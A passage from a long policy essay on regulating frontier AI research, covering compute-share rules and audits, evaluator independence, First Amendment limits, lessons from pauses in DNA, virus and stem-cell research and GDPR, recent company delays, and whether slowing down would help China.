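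Their main suggestion is to set minimums for other uses of computation instead of a maximum for research. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its computation to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. If it had 100,000 chips, at least 70,000 would serve customers and at least 25,000 would do published safety work, leaving at most 5,000 for training, experiments and AI researchers. The auditors would not have to classify the work on those 5,000, because the company could use them as it liked. They would mainly have to confirm that the 70,000 served customers, which they could check against requests and payments. A company could still cheat by selling cheap computation to a friendly firm that did its research, so the auditors would also have to check who the customers were.

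Auditors would check that research done with the safety share was published, rather than try to judge its purpose. If a company secretly used those chips to make its models more capable, it would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its rivals. But researchers might make their safety experiments less relevant by leaving out the company's best methods for fear of revealing them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the share at about 5 per cent, let researchers ask auditors for exemptions, and increase the share if the arrangement worked. Even then, they assume that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the company's computation would.

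Another option from Lifland and colleagues would let a company use a model in AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei proposed. Auditors would have to examine what newer models did and decide whether it counted as research. The group thinks this is feasible with practice, but many cases would be hard to classify, such as an agent fixing a fault in software used for both customer service and training.

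The minimums are easier to check, but most of the delay they create would come while models were still fairly weak, and Lifland and colleagues care most about slowing progress later. Ideally, they would limit risk itself, for example to an average of 1 per cent per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. This comes closest to their goal, but it depends on the kind of probability that experts cannot agree on. It also leaves an assessor much more room for favouritism than an auditor has when counting chips. As Lifland and colleagues point out, a hostile government could use such judgements against a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased.

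The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would wait for evidence before restricting anything. It proposes setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research, and encouraging a company to move resources elsewhere only if it crosses one. Officials would still need the same access beforehand, or they would not know when a company had crossed a threshold.

### Leaks, conflicts of interest and staff

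Companies reasonably fear that inspectors will leak their secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

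Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only summaries and sending the details to regulators through the secure channels that financial auditors already use. Letting inspectors read the most valuable files on the company's machines, without taking copies, would be safer still. Otherwise, one government office would hold the secrets of every leading laboratory, and spies could steal them all by breaking into it.

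The evaluators' independence is a harder problem. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm it pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a business partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

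As it did at OpenAI, METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. That is encouraging, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. A legislature could make access compulsory and have a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

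Agencies also lack staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that under a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release, a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. If understaffing caused such delays, models would be approved by default.

A regulator may need fairly few people, though. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 550 weeks of work a year, or roughly a dozen full-time staff. Security inspections and tests for weapons risks would need many more, but the total would still be modest for a government. Recruitment is probably the greater obstacle, because the few people who can do this work can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

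### What free-speech law protects

An American regulator would also have to respect the First Amendment, which protects much scientific writing and some computer code. The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The government treated the program as a munition and required a licence to export it, which in practice covered publishing it online. Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking.

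The decision is less useful to AI companies than people often suppose. The panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas, and objected particularly to the officials' almost unlimited discretion. The ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech. In 2001, however, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

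A law that required researchers to get a licence before publishing a paper on a better training method would probably fail in court. A general limit on computation has a much better chance, because running the method on 50,000 chips uses electricity and produces a machine that can act, and the limit applies whatever ideas the developer holds. A company could still argue that training is a step towards producing speech, much as filming is a step towards a film, and none of these cases settled that question.

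Model weights fall somewhere in between. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Hardly anyone learns an idea by reading billions of numbers, as people can by reading source code. A ban on publishing weights is still easier to challenge than a duty to protect them from theft, because a company that guards its weights is not trying to communicate them.

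Reporting duties raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. Judges are usually more tolerant of duties to disclose plain commercial facts. A California law asking how many chips a company used for automated research would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring the company to publish its opinion on whether AI might end humanity. The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish safety research could be vulnerable for the same reason, and a legislature could reduce that risk by having companies send the code and results confidentially to an inspector.

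## What regulation would do to AI research

A rule on unreleased research might do more harm than good even if it survived in court and inspectors could enforce it. The expected-value test combines that harm into a single figure, but the harm would fall on different people, including some who would never train a frontier model.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The leading laboratories would mainly lose time. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was already "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Fortune, 2026). In November he wrote that holding back models, inside the company and commercially, had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He still predicts that the laboratories would benefit from a common slowdown, because alignment and security could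 catch up. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also supports the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", but he warned that oversight should not end up with a handful of companies, according to The Indian Express.

The bills now before Congress would exempt most small firms, which would therefore feel the effects indirectly. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, opposes restrictions that give established laboratories control of frontier AI. "Protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal,'" he wrote. TechRadar's *The big AI 'slowdown' battle explained* suggests that limits on data centres could hurt smaller AI businesses, which usually rent their computing power.

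Small firms would have time to catch up if the leading companies paused development. Some might also get cheaper access to existing models. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a temporary pause could require the leading companies to spend all their computation on serving customers. A startup that builds on another company's model would probably welcome the extra capacity, though it would wait longer for a better model.

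Universities seldom have the money to cross a compute threshold, but they depend on models that other people have trained. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that downloadable models had made possible much of the research that requires looking inside a model. Downloadable models also help chemists and social scientists, who can keep a copy and repeat a study later. Companies often withdraw older closed models, and then nobody can reproduce the results obtained with them. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models could therefore harm even a university laboratory that the law exempted.

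Academics could also gain a lot from some rules. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a minimum share of computation for published safety research would give them the results of experiments that few university groups could run themselves.

Developers of open-weight models stand to lose the most from regulation, since they cannot withdraw a model that others have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor saw open models as a way to counter the concentration of power in a few companies. In their 2024 review of the evidence, they found little sign that open language models helped wrongdoers more than closed models or internet searches did. In one exercise by the RAND research organisation, participants with access to open models were no better at developing biological weapons than a control group with only the internet.

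That result concerned much weaker models than those of 2026, so little can be inferred from it about the open models that a law would now restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that open image generators had already done more harm than closed ones, because people used them to make intimate images of real people without consent. Open-weight developers could gain from a rule that slowed only the largest training runs, much as Spinellis thought OpenAI's competitors would have gained from the 2023 pause.

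Safety researchers would lose access to the models they most need to study. Goldman (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden policy that limited its use for AI research, then reversed the policy by the following day. The episode shows how easily a limit on AI research can restrict people it isn't aimed at, because someone who wants to detect deception in a model runs many of the same experiments as someone who wants to make the model more capable.

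According to Amodei's argument for pacing, safety researchers would also gain the most from a slowdown because they would have more time. That gain would depend on how companies used the time. A company could comply with a delay but do little for safety if it kept its safety team the same size and assigned everyone else to design the next model.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

These are all predictions, but other sciences have worked under comparable restrictions. The best-known case began in July 1974, when a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They were particularly worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about inserting DNA from tumour viruses. Nobody had been hurt, and no law enforced the request, but scientists seem to have respected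 it.

The Asilomar conference in February 1975 replaced the pause with safety precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and assigned others to four levels of laboratory containment. The NIH relaxed most of the restrictions from 1979, after experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than biologists had feared.

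Recombinant DNA research flourished despite the pause. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. Nobody can say whether patients would have had it sooner without the pause, because no country with a similar research base went ahead without restrictions.

The guidelines did affect who won the race to make insulin. A Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene needed the highest level of containment, so in 1978 it took its experiment to Porton Down, a British government site built for work on dangerous germs. Genentech's partners assembled the gene chemically, which avoided the strictest rules, and they succeeded first. A compute threshold could similarly favour developers who find a method the threshold does not cover.

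A rule on frontier training resembles the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research because both would apply before an accident and could loosen as people learned more. But biologists could test their fears with a simple experiment, checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equally simple test of whether a future AI system would escape human control. Voluntary restraint is also harder to maintain in AI because the commercial race is much larger, whereas most of the biologists depended on public grants and had no shareholders. Monitoring would be easier for AI, since a regulator would need to watch only a few frontier developers, while hundreds of laboratories could work with recombinant DNA.

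### The pause on virus research

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research on viruses. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The government asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily.

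The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let 10 of them continue. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so some of the affected scientists were adapting the virus to mice to test vaccines and treatments. Funding became available again in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

The pause stopped so few projects that it would be hard to measure how much science was lost, but it shows how difficult it is to word such a rule. Officials decided that nearly half of the stopped projects should continue, partly because they helped protect people from the virus. A ban on modifying advanced AI models would create the same problem for safety researchers.

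The pause was supposed to give experts time to weigh the risks, which took more than three years. AI can go through several generations of models in that time. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no fixed end date and could likewise last much longer than its supporters expect.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The virus pause applied only to federal money, so a scientist with a private backer could legally continue, but a rule on AI training would apply to a company's own spending. Virologists also had a fairly specific danger in mind, a more transmissible version of a known virus, whereas AI developers often cannot say what a new model will be able to do.

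### Stem cells and the laboratories that recovered

President George W. Bush's stem-cell policy provides better measurements of how restrictions affect research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. States and private donors could still fund both.

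Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the effect of Bush's stem-cell policy. They counted how often American and foreign scientists later cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy, and did the same for a control group of 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields had taken off in the United States in 1998 and looked similarly promising, but the policy affected only stem cells. They used the change in American work relative to foreign work in the control group to estimate what would have happened to stem-cell research without the policy.

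Furman and colleagues found that American laboratories produced 35 to 40 per cent fewer papers building on earlier stem-cell research than expected. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners then led a recovery. Furman and colleagues think that the elite universities found other sources of money, while foreign partners could work under looser rules.

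This is a careful study, but citations are an imperfect measure of research. They would not capture a laboratory that gave up the subject and started something unrelated, or one that invented a completely new way of making stem cells. The baseline is also complicated, because Bush's policy provided the first federal grants for this research. Scientists had expected a more generous policy after the Clinton administration invited applications in 2000.

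The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the more favourable view that the restrictions increased total funding by prompting states, industry and charities to contribute. Perhaps they did in the end, but the money came slowly. New Jersey, the first state to fund projects, did so in December 2005, after most of the measured shortfall.

The stem-cell researchers could replace federal money with private money, but more money would not help an AI company under a training limit, because the limit would prohibit the run itself. The company could try to move the run abroad, though export controls on chips could make that difficult. A binding limit might therefore reduce the restricted work by more than 40 per cent and for longer, as its supporters would intend.

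The uneven recovery is probably more relevant. Well-connected universities found a way round the policy, while others had more trouble. If an AI rule required every research group to obtain special permission or build a secure laboratory, Stanford would comply long before a small college did. This is a good reason to set high thresholds and give academics access to secure facilities they cannot afford themselves.

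### Data protection and the missing apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a test case for a compliance duty that applies to nearly everybody. It covers any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps available on Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of available apps disappeared when GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages attempts also prevents some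 successes. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the long-run benefit to consumers from apps would fall by 32 per cent.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed that GDPR was responsible. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store on a large scale, and 116,654 apps disappeared on a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store had to follow the same law but did not see a similar collapse, losing roughly a tenth of its apps both before and after GDPR. Europe also produced less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of the world's Android apps.

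The comparison with Apple is a strong reason to doubt the headline figure, and it also weakens the 32 per cent estimate, which depends on attributing the fall in new apps to GDPR. But some of the loss was probably real. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Google's clean-up cannot easily explain those answers, and the survey missed developers who had left the business.

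GDPR applies to hobbyists as well as large companies, so it is a poor guide to laws such as SB 53, whose main duties fall on a few frontier developers. It would be a much better guide to a law that required approval for small experiments. Researchers try many training methods before one works, and they cannot tell beforehand which one will. Requiring a licence for every attempt could prevent good ideas from being found, just as GDPR may have kept good apps off the market.

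### What delays have cost AI companies so far

In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared that people would use it for spam and propaganda. It published the model after finding "no strong evidence of misuse" during the staged release. Critics cite this as a false alarm, but the delay did little harm to OpenAI, which went on to lead the industry.

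Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but chose not to release it for fear of starting an arms race. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive". OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic lost money by holding back and did not prevent the race, as supporters of a compulsory rule would predict.

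In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, and at the end of that month halted the rollout of the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own researchers' safety concerns. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has also postponed its stock-market listing over safety fears.

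Outsiders cannot easily tell how much research OpenAI lost. The August pause left some work running, and staff could use the time to improve the software and plan experiments. A short interruption that a company plans for itself should also disrupt research less than one that an official imposes halfway through a run. The pauses are good evidence that a leading laboratory can stop part of its training for weeks and keep its position, but weak evidence about the effects of a halt of several years.

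Other companies might have gained while OpenAI slowed down. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was making heavy use of its unreleased Model 2 and had not committed to an internal pause. It quoted a warning that if everyone else paced their work, this "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first". Americans have the same worry about China, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so one law could bind them both.

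On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

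Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced a six-week delay. This does not show that delay is good for business, since investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend, which Anthropic did not confirm, that it had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The share price could have reflected the delay, the rumours or neither. The rise is still some evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, though they might react differently to a delay of six months.

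The staff transfers may be more informative than the share price. Engineers who could have improved the next model will now work on protecting it, which takes effort away from capabilities research. But much of that loss is a change in what the researchers study, and counting only the delayed model would leave out any discoveries those 100 people made about alignment.

No one seems to have published a measurement of what it has cost companies to comply with SB 53 or with the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. In 2021 the European Commission forecast that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system costing €170,000, or about 4 per cent. It was considering products such as recruitment software, so the forecast cannot be used for frontier models. For the largest developers, writing a safety framework is probably cheap compared with training a model,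 and most already had similar documents. Waiting could cost far more, because expensive chips and staff might sit idle.

### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

A U.S. law can make every American laboratory wait, but not a Chinese one. President Trump argues against a slowdown mainly because he fears it would help China. He also thinks existing government oversight of AI models is enough.

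Chinese authorities distrust the proposal for the opposite reason. They have called appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and a "Cold War" move to keep the United States ahead. Each government suspects that slowing down would benefit the other. These suspicions could both be correct if the Americans have in mind a slowdown that binds only the United States, and the Chinese have in mind one that binds both countries and so preserves the American lead.

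Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company delayed a release by six weeks and Chinese developers did not, that lead would shrink by roughly 12 to 23 per cent. American companies could tolerate one such delay, but a rule that slowed every generation of models would gradually eliminate the lead unless it slowed Chinese developers too.

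Lifland and colleagues think that slowing American AI research would also slow Chinese research. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and they could steal American algorithms or weights. If American laboratories moved more slowly, there would be less to copy.

Some of the strongest support for this reply comes from China hawks. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* claims that Chinese developers "do not have the ability to independently train state-of-the-art models". If that is true, they could hardly overtake the Americans while the Americans slowed down, because they would soon run out of better models to imitate. A politician who says both that China copies everything and that it would race ahead during an American pause needs to explain how both can be true.

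Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the claim is hard to justify. Researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. Laboratories everywhere distil their own models and one another's. Paper counts do not show how good the best Chinese model would be without American help, but a country with so many researchers could presumably make a lot of progress on its own.

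Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, both countries now progress at the same pace, and a rule slows American developers by 20 or 50 per cent. The table shows how long the lead would last, depending on how much of China's progress comes from copying and would therefore slow along with American progress.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Lead disappears if the US slows by 20% | Lead disappears if the US slows by 50% |
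|---|---|---|
| None | After 3.75 years | After 1.5 years |
| Half | After 7.5 years | After 3 years |
| All | Never | Never |

If none of China's progress depended on copying the United States, a 20 per cent slowdown would shorten the American lead by 2.4 months each year. If half of China's progress depended on copying, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year. A modest slowdown therefore leaves several years to negotiate, even without any copying, while a long halt does not.

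The illustration may understate what the United States would lose by slowing down, because its lead might otherwise grow. Research automation would help most where chips are plentiful, and the AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. American companies could use that advantage to run many more AI systems as researchers, if regulation allowed it.

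Anthropic wants to enlarge the lead by other means. It has asked governments to tighten controls on advanced chips and disrupt distillation. It says this could give democracies a commanding position by 2028 and would also help safety talks with Chinese experts. In the example above, if half of Chinese progress came from copying and the United States stopped it, China would advance at half its present pace. American developers could then slow by up to half without reducing their lead. Amodei's combination of pacing at home and export controls abroad is therefore more coherent than it first appears, provided Chinese researchers do not replace the lost copying with their own work.

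ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that China can develop competitive models with less total computing power than America, since even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. A chip shortage would mainly limit how widely China could deploy AI and how many approaches it could try. If so, export controls protect America's lead in using AI better than its lead in building the most capable model.

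Trump's argument also assumes that China is pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence. If he is right, an American slowdown would be less dangerous than Trump thinks, at least for now. But companies may have different aims from their government, and the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has said that his company is pursuing general intelligence. Beijing could also change its goals if American laboratories seemed close to succeeding.

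The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The governments planned another exchange by November. Amodei has welcomed the reporting channel, but it only helps officials respond to an accident and does not slow anyone's training.

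Competition with China is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A five-year American halt would put the whole lead at risk unless China joined it or proved unable to advance alone. A 60-day wait is harder to judge because the delays would add up over successive models. A duty to protect model weights from theft would probably lengthen the American lead, and Trump's argument is no reason to oppose it.
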